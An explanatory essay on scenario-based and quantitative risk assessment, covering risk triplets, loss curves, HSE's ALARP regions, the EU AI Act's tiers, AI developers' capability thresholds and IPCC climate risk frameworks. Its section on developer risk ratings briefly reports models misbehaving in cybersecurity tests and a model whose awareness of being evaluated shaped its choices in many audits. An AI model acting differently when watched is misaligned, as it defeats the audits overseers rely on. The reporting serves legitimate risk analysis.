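# Scenario-based and quantitative methods for estimating the size of AI risks

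## What the size of a risk means and how it can be expressed

Risk assessment means judging how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Likelihood and severity together make up the size of a risk, or its risk magnitude. Artificial intelligence is a new and awkward case. Some people worry that AI systems will turn down loan applicants unfairly, others that they will help someone build a biological weapon, and a regulator with a limited budget has to decide how much attention each worry deserves. Most laws and company policies on AI assign a system to a category such as "high" or "limited" risk, which determines the duties that apply. Climate scientists, nuclear engineers and insurers instead describe how things could go wrong and estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, often in numbers. Their methods rest on a fairly small set of ideas, most of which predate modern AI.

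### The triplet

Much of the field still starts from the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They first distinguish a hazard, a source of possible harm, from a risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

To state a risk, an analyst then has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what follows if it happens. Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, *s*, with a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. The risk is the whole list of these triplets:

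R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) illustrates one line of such a list. The scenario is a fire or explosion, its likelihood is 0.01%, and its consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, and some environmental problems and reputational harm. So the consequence need not be a single quantity. Each scenario is a category; "pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the same accident would be counted twice.

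An obvious objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, and Kaplan and Garrick accepted that it had some merit. They proposed adding one more line, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from evidence, as with any other line. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet, or it would already have its own line. This is substantial evidence after thousands of reactor-years without a surprise, but very little after two years with a new technology. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that the alternatives to building reactors have unlisted scenarios too, so the objection applies equally to them.

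### Why one number is not enough

People often reduce the triplet to a product. The TU Delft textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the common version, which is the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Adding up these products for every scenario over a year gives the expected annual loss, which insurers call the average annual loss.

In any year, an imaginary warehouse company has a 50% chance of a flood that costs $2 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion that costs $1 billion.

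| | Flood | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Loss if it happens | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Expected annual loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 99.9% | 1% |

The flood and the explosion have the same expected annual loss. Suppose the company holds $50 million in reserve. A flood every year for a decade would cost it $20 million, which would be painful but affordable. One explosion would cost twenty times its reserve and bankrupt it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk because it is of some use to a person who cares about average losses but inadequate for anyone who puts extra weight on the extremes.

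The average is useful to an insurer with many thousands of unrelated clients like this one, because it will pay out close to the average per client each year and can set its premiums accordingly. This method fails when the loss is too large for anyone to pool, or when all the clients suffer it at once.

A loss-exceedance curve shows the probability and size of losses separately, whereas their product combines them into one number. The horizontal axis is the size of a loss, and the height of the curve is the chance of losing at least that much in a given year. For the flood, the curve stays at 50% up to $2 million, then drops to zero. For the explosion, it stays at 0.1% up to $1 billion. The flood's curve is much higher and the explosion's extends much further, but the areas under them are equal because the two risks have the same expected annual loss. *Methodology*, from the UN's disaster-risk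 office (UNDRR), explains that the area under the curve is the expected annual loss.

With more scenarios the blocks stack into a staircase. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial paper, works through a place that can suffer at most one hurricane a year:

| Hurricane | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 | 45,000 |
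| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 | 48,000 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 | 55,000 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 278,000, but no single year produces that loss. In 91 years out of 100 there is no hurricane and the loss is zero, and in the others it is at least 1,000,000. Adding the chances from the top gives points on the curve, such as a 0.9% chance per year of a loss of 8,000,000 or more. Insurers take the reciprocal of this chance and call it the return period, which here is about 111 years. The term misleads many people. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk* stresses that a return period describes chance, not timing, so even a 1-in-1,000-year loss has a 5% chance of occurring during the fifty-year life of a bridge.

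Kaplan and Garrick concluded that the risk is the curve itself, not its average. Two curves can cross, with one design worse for small accidents and the other worse for large ones. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that nobody can then say which risk is bigger without first deciding how much worse a large accident is than several small ones.

### Chance and ignorance

A fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on each face, and no amount of study will let a player predict the next throw. Engineers call this aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, the odds themselves are also uncertain. This second uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and throwing the die a few hundred times would reduce it.

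The line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, draw it pragmatically, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. A review by the US National Academies quotes guidance for earthquake analysts stating that, conceptually, all uncertainty may come from lack of knowledge. The distinction still matters in practice because it separates the uncertainties worth spending research money on from those a planner has to accept.

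Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for how often something happens over many trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which can apply to an event that will happen once or never. They defined degrees of confidence by comparison with drawing from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Being 63.2% confident of something means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An analyst who is uncertain about a frequency can then assign probabilities to its possible values.

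Suppose two analysts both put the warehouse's yearly chance of an explosion at 1 in 1,000. One has records from thousands of similar buildings and is sure of the rate. The other is 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 10,000, but sees a 10% chance that something is badly wrong with the building and the rate is 91 in 10,000, which also averages out to 1 in 1,000. Both would draw the same curve, but the second analyst has good reason to order an inspection first. Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single curve with a family of curves to show this difference, each marked with the analyst's confidence that the true frequency is no higher than that curve shows.

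### Words, scores and numbers

Not every assessment produces a curve. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three types of assessment. A qualitative assessment uses non-numerical levels, such as "low" or "severe". A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions are the same in every context, so a 2% chance in one report is twice a 1% chance in another. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or scores whose values have meaning only within a particular scheme. For example, a 4 on one agency's five-point severity scale is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and it may not match a 4 on another agency's scale.

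*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the UK's National Risk Register as an example of a semi-quantitative approach. The register places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other.

Paté-Cornell criticises purely qualitative analysis because it gives no rational way to compare risks that compete for the same money, and because it usually ignores how one failure can make another more likely. She accepts it where the right action is obvious, and says it is often unavoidable in an emergency. Numerical estimates can look more precise than the data justify. PreventionWeb gives the hypothetical example of a flood model that estimates 388,123 people affected when the data can support only an order of magnitude. Touzet and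 colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn that people give figures too much weight when they look precise.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers usually estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps they know more about.

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and, beneath it, the failures that could cause it, joined by AND where all of them must occur and by OR where any one is enough. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree whose top event is a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with branches such as AI producing convincing fakes AND human reviewers failing to catch them. The analyst can then find the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster, which are natural places to put safeguards.

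An event tree starts from a single event and branches at each question about what happens next. In another of their sketches, a company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The questions are then whether someone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences miss the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. If the chances of "yes" were 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 1 in 100 (figures invented here for illustration), the worst path would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

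Each chance in that product has to be the chance given that the earlier steps have happened, and many analyses get this wrong. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a flood has knocked out both, joint failure becomes about eleven times more likely, although each pump on its own is almost as reliable as before.

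### How low is low enough

An estimate of a risk does not settle what to do about it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has one of the best-developed frameworks for deciding, which it published in 1988 and still uses with the principles unchanged. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are at the top, and the regulator rules them out whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom and are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks are in between, and people put up with them for the sake of the benefits, on condition that whoever creates the risk keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

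HSE gives numbers for the boundaries when the risk is death, as guidelines rather than rigid limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. The boundary is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for everyone.

The test inside the tolerable region goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it only spared five people bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150. A less clear-cut example is a measure that cuts the yearly risk of death for 100 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It prevents 0.005 deaths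 a year on average, worth £5,000 at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. If the measure cost £6,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would very likely require it. HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit at which the disproportion becomes gross, and allows a higher ratio where the initial risk is higher.

HSE also sets a separate limit for large accidents instead of judging them by their average deaths per year. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. For exactly 50 deaths, that limit equals an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The average would be ten times higher at a site with 1,000 neighbours who each face the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

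Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, only as part of an option with its costs and benefits. HSE agrees for risks in the middle of its range but disagrees for those at the top, because it holds that individuals have a right to some protection whatever others stand to gain. Applying HSE's approach therefore requires an estimate good enough to show which region a risk is in.

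That is much harder to come by for AI. Touzet and colleagues describe a field with little historical data, in which outside researchers often cannot examine the models and developers have no blueprint of a system's internal logic, because an optimisation process produced it. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from ignorance rather than chance. They think this makes structured scenarios and explicit probabilities more useful. Some would use scenarios without numbers, others would ask experts directly for one overall probability or stay with categories, and some think any figure would do more harm than good. They disagree about how much of this apparatus can be applied to AI.

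## The case for sorting AI into risk tiers

The case for risk tiers starts from the shortage of data. For example, nobody knows, even roughly, how many good candidates a program for ranking job applicants will wrongly reject each year, or how much harm each rejection does. If the seller's legal duties depended on those figures, it would hire an analyst who produced low estimates, the regulator would find another who produced high ones, and a judge would have no good way to choose between them. The EU's AI Act avoids this dispute by listing recruitment software as high-risk, so the seller can find its tier mostly from what its product is for.

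With risk tiers, a company can know which rules will apply to its system before it writes any code. Lawyers call this legal certainty, and it matters more when the penalties are large. Breaking the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and engaging in a banned practice can cost up to €35 million or 7%. Fines this large would be hard to justify if the company's offence were getting a probability wrong.

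Tiers also take little work to apply. An inspector can compare a product's purpose with a list and then check the paperwork, without a team of modellers. Most companies never face this check. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* places the vast majority of AI applications, from spam filters to video games, in the lowest tier, where the Act sets no mandatory requirements.

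Even a very good risk estimate might not change what a regulator does, because a regulator has few options. It can ban a system, require safeguards, require disclosure or leave the system alone. If the same safeguards would be right whether the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, years of work to narrow that range would not change the decision.

Some of the disagreement is about values, and data cannot settle questions such as how bad a wrongly refused asylum claim is compared with a power cut. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable bias or loss of privacy, and argues that such trade-offs need political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis. Elected lawmakers can debate a list in public and voters can follow the debate, whereas few people could debate or follow a loss-exceedance curve.

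### How the AI Act assigns tiers

Article 3 of the Act defines risk in the usual way, as probability combined with severity. Lawmakers judged whole classes of use in advance and wrote the resulting tiers into the law, so a company does not calculate its own risk to find its tier.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Ban |
| High | Exam grading, credit scoring, AI safety components in medical devices | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
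| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, and building face databases by indiscriminate scraping. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a missing person.

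The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover a general image generator that nobody designed for this purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on how much they reduce the likelihood of such images, so even the top tier sometimes requires a judgement about probability.

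A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. One is through product safety law: the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself the product, and existing EU law requires an independent body to assess that product. The other is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and welfare
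- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Article 6(3) exempts a system in Annex III that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that spots duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not. A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Providers apply the exemption themselves, but they have to document their reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

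Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to Annex III if it belongs to one of the eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including how widely people use the system, how independently it acts, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and the likely benefits. Most of these factors relate to the likelihood or severity of harm, but the Act has no weights or formula for combining them. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

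### Risk management inside the high tier

Under the Act, a system's tier mainly determines who has to do a risk assessment, though critics sometimes write as though the tier replaced the assessment. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, and must judge the residual risk, the risk left after the safeguards, to be acceptable.

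Teichmann compares the Act's tiers with HSE's three regions. Banned practices correspond to the unacceptable region, high-risk systems to the tolerable one, and the lower tiers to the broadly acceptable one. The comparison helps, but the Act, unlike HSE, puts no numbers on its boundaries. Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" through design, whereas the British test depends on whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. Teichmann reads that cost test into the Act, although the wording points to a stricter one. A provider therefore knows that it must reach an acceptable residual risk but not what level that is, so the tiers offer much more legal certainty about how a system is classified than about whether it complies.

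### Models with no single use

Sorting AI by a list of uses does not work well for a model that can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts. The EU AI Act therefore has a separate class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the EU market or society on a large scale.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

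6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

This total is just below the threshold. Training on 20 trillion tokens would raise it to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Few people would think the extra text makes the second model a different kind of danger. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, because a smaller model with better training data can outperform a larger one.

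But the compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate its compute before training starts, and there is little room for argument about the result. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the Act lets a developer above it argue that its model is an exception, and lets the Commission add a model below it to the class based on benchmark results, number of users or other criteria. The Commission can also change the threshold. Developers of models in the class have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They can use an EU code of practice to show compliance.

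### What applies at the end of 2026

The most detailed tier is still mostly waiting to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already applicable |
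| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The transparency rules started in August 2026, and the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that the Commission has published guidelines on them. The high-risk duties were due to start at the same time, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

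A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Guidance on classification was also late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, according to Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 19 May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include practical examples. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. That version will not be binding, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge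 that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Omnibus also changed which AI systems are in the high tier. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moved to its own sectoral law, which the Commission must amend with matching AI requirements by August 2028. These changes make some cases clearer, but a company that began preparing in 2024 has since seen the definition, the deadline and in some cases the governing law change. The tiers have therefore been slow to provide the certainty that their defenders promise.

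### Categories inside AI companies

AI developers sort their own models in a similar way, using capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers capabilities "relating to the synthesis of non-novel weapons", and CB-2 covers those "relating to the synthesis of novel weapons". Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for comparable models.

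For AI research itself, Anthropic looks partly at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. The doubling is a threshold, so what matters is whether the pace has reached it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary of the evaluation.

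Anthropic rates another danger, misalignment, in words. A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Mythos 5.2. In a report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it had called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The Mythos 5.2 system card then treated alignment risk as a "delta", or change from earlier assessments, according to a section heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

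Much of the underlying argument is therefore in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). It builds an overall judgement from a chain of verbal claims. For example, it concludes from four supporting claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The company's alignment tests and its experience with earlier models each suggest that it is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of the actual training process.

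The combined strength of four such claims depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds and that each claim alone would reduce the chance of hidden misalignment to 1 in 4. Together, the four claims reduce it to about 1 in 80 if they are independent, but only to 1 in 4 if they all rest on the same evidence. The words "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" are compatible with either result.

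One possible shared weakness is that a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 showed signs of letting this awareness shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That seems a fair criticism of a rating that relies partly on such audits.

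Such coarse labels also make errors hard to spot. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5, whose summary had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body had "very low". Later that summer, the same one-word difference reflected a real change of judgement rather than an error.

### Too much and too little

The most common complaint about the AI Act's tiers is that they depend on the field in which a system is used, not on the circumstances of its use. For example, a bakery might use software to rank 20 job applicants a year, with the owner still reading every application. A national retailer might use the same software to rank two million a year and automatically reject the bottom half. Both uses fall in the same tier, although the retailer exposes 100,000 times as many people to the software's mistakes and has nobody to catch them.

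Some worrying uses are outside the high-risk tier. The Act does not cover military AI. A chatbot that lonely or ill people rely on for health advice may also fall outside the high-risk rules if it does not legally count as a medical device. Its provider may then have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine.

Defenders answer that the Act has ways to correct such errors. Article 6(3) takes harmless tools out of the high tier, the guidelines are meant to help with borderline cases, and the Commission can update Annex III. Duties within the tier can vary too, since the Act requires human oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context. The retailer should therefore need much stronger oversight than the bakery.

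This answers the objection that the tiers include too much better than the objection that they include too little. A provider can exempt its own system as soon as it has documented why the system qualifies. Adding a dangerous use takes longer, and the Commission can do it only within the eight existing areas. Anything else requires new legislation. The bans on sexual deepfakes show that lawmakers will legislate, but those bans came two years after the original Act.

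To use the exemption, a provider has to judge whether its system poses a "significant risk", which is the kind of judgment the tiers were supposed to spare it. Defenders of the tiers can reasonably reply that this affects only borderline cases, and that most companies can still look up which tier applies. One proposal would keep the tiers but apply them to specific scenarios instead of whole fields.

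### Capability as a source of risk

Touzet and colleagues raise a different objection, aimed mostly at AI developers. They argue that model capabilities are ["sources of risks, not risks themselves"]. A capability score is one input to a risk estimate, which also needs to cover who might misuse the model, whom they would target and what would stand in their way. The estimate should be expressed in units of likelihood and harm.

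AI systems with the same underlying capability can pose different risks, depending on who gets access and how well the safeguards and vetting work. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

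One can accept all this and still favor thresholds. A developer can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, but the harm becomes visible only afterwards, when it may be too late to withdraw the model. A threshold that triggers safeguards early does not have to measure harm, just as a smoke alarm does not have to measure how much of the house will burn down. The 10²⁵ line works the same way, at an even earlier stage.

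It is a mistake to treat the trigger as a measure of the size of the risk, because the label "CB-1" doesn't indicate how many additional attacks a model would make possible or how many people they would kill. A government choosing between stricter safeguards on models and a larger stockpile of vaccines would need at least a rough idea of both.

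## How climate assessment sizes risks and their interactions

Climate scientists have long had to assess risks that depend on where people live and how they prepare. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body, reviews published climate research and reports on it to governments. Its risk framework is detailed enough that Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose applying it to the AI Act.

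*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems. When the harm comes from the climate itself, the risk depends on the hazard (the damaging event or trend, such as a flood), exposure (the people, property and ecosystems in its path) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm).

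### One flood, two cities

Easton and Weston are imaginary cities on similar rivers. Each has the same chance of the same flood.

| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the flood in a year (hazard) | 2% | 2% |
| People on low ground (exposure) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of them the flood would kill (vulnerability) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if the flood happens | 1 | 100 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.02 | 2 |

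Weston's risk is 100 times Easton's because its exposure and vulnerability are each ten times greater. Suppose warming doubles the chance of the flood to 4%, but Weston installs sirens and shelters that bring its death rate down to Easton's. The flood would then kill 10 people in Weston, and expected deaths would fall from 2 a year to 0.4, although the hazard has doubled.

Reisinger and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write that "flood risk" has risen if they have only studied how often rivers flood. River management has reduced flood risk in many parts of the world. An author who assumes that exposure and vulnerability will stay constant must say so, because the assumption can change whether the risk appears to rise or fall.

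The IPCC does not require multiplying the determinants of risk together. Its definition covers risks that nobody can quantify, as long as the author gives some sense of how uncertain the harm is.

### Response as a fourth determinant

A response such as Weston's sirens can fail or damage something else, and Reisinger and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of risk. For example, bioenergy crops can displace food crops.

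*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) instead makes response a fourth determinant of risk, alongside the other three. Six people worked on both papers, so this is more an extension of the IPCC's framework than an attack on it. In one of the paper's cases, small-scale Caribbean fishers turn to the shallows as catches in open water decline, and some of their methods damage coral reefs. Reefs absorb 97% of wave energy on average, so the fishers' response to one risk leaves their homes more exposed to hurricanes, which an assessment of fish stocks alone would miss.

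IPCC reports had long counted people's capacity to respond as part of their vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues separate the two because decision makers can choose how to respond, including by doing nothing. Separating them can lead to double counting. For example, an analyst would count Weston's sirens twice by listing them as a response and also using the lower death rate they produce as Weston's vulnerability.

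### Three levels of complexity

Each determinant has components, which Simpson and colleagues call drivers. Heavy rain is a driver of hazard, and poor access to shelter is a driver of vulnerability. The researchers sort assessments into three categories by how many interactions the analyst considers.

A category 1 assessment has one driver for each determinant. For example, railway lines buckled during the European heatwave of 2018. A simple assessment of the risk to transport would cover the heat (hazard), how much heat the rails could tolerate (vulnerability), how long they were exposed (exposure), and how low rivers restricted shipping, the alternative to rail (response).

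In Category 2, each determinant can have several drivers, which can affect one another. In the Attica region of Greece, strong winds, drought and heat together produced wildfires that killed more than 100 people. Elsewhere, low rivers disrupted shipping and left some nuclear plants without enough cooling water, so operators shut the plants down. Some interactions reduced the damage. While northern and central Europe were dry, extra rain and good growing conditions in southern Europe partly made up for the lost crops and limited the rise in food prices.

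Category 3 adds interactions between whole risks. For example, Cape Town nearly ran out of water in 2018 after a three-year drought. Wealthy residents invested in private water supplies, which threatened the city's income from water bills when it could also lose money from tourism. The strain on its budget made it politically harder for the city to pay for desalination. Planners had not considered this combination before the drought. The city later recognised that clearing invasive plants from its catchments was the most cost-effective way to get more water, and that clearing also reduces wildfire risk.

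### Aggregate, compounding and cascading interactions

Simpson and colleagues found at least a dozen terms for complex risks in recent IPCC reports, often chosen by individual authors, and propose using three.

Risks **aggregate** when independent drivers or events add up, as when a wildfire and an earthquake strike the same region. The region suffers the damage from both, though neither makes the other more likely or more severe.

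They **compound** when drivers or risks affect each other. Suppose a heatwave alone would destroy 10% of a harvest and a drought alone 20%. If the losses simply added up, the total would be 30%. But dry soil cannot cool the air by evaporation, so the drought makes the heat worse, and the two together might destroy half the harvest. (These figures are only illustrative.)

Risks **cascade** when one triggers others. For example, drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes later give way in landslides that threaten homes and rivers.

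An analyst can use these definitions to decide what to look for, but they don't include a formula for the size of an interaction. For that, Simpson and colleagues suggest other tools, including causal diagrams drawn up with experts, "what if" exercises and computer models. They also accept that many assessments will have to start in category 1 and add interactions as the evidence improves.

### How researchers build the scenarios

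All of this depends on how much the climate changes, which depends on what people do over the coming decades. Climate researchers therefore use scenarios, which are plausible and internally consistent descriptions of how the future might develop. The IPCC relies on these scenarios but no longer produces them. A research project called ScenarioMIP coordinates the main set, and *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version.

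Climate assessment starts with a story about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Most teams take theirs from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a standard set of such stories. They turn the story into yearly emissions using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together. They then adjust the figures so every scenario starts from the same historical emissions. Climate modelling groups feed the emissions into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and carbon cycle, to calculate changes in temperature and rainfall. Finally, other researchers combine those changes with assumptions about exposure and vulnerability to study the harm.

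Each run takes so much computing power that modellers can afford only a few scenarios. The new set has seven.

| Scenario | Emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | High until the second half of the century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | Current policies, frozen as of 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
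| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C but does not return to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more than in Very Low, then returns to it by 2100 |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible, then returns to it by 2100 |

Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming in 2100 to range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C across the set of scenarios. Those figures are central estimates. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

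The scenarios also leave out any effect of climate change on the economy. Researchers add the damage later, so including it in the scenarios would count it twice. But this makes the High scenario somewhat artificial, since its economy develops as if three degrees of warming did no harm.

### Burning embers

In 2001 the IPCC introduced a diagram to show how risk grows with temperature. Each risk has a vertical bar that changes colour as the temperature rises, and the colours gave the diagrams their nickname, "burning embers". The first ones covered five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and harm to unique ecosystems. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, give the current scale:

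| Colour | Risk level | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No impact that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Impacts that they can detect and attribute with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts that are largely irreversible or persistent, with limited ability to adapt |

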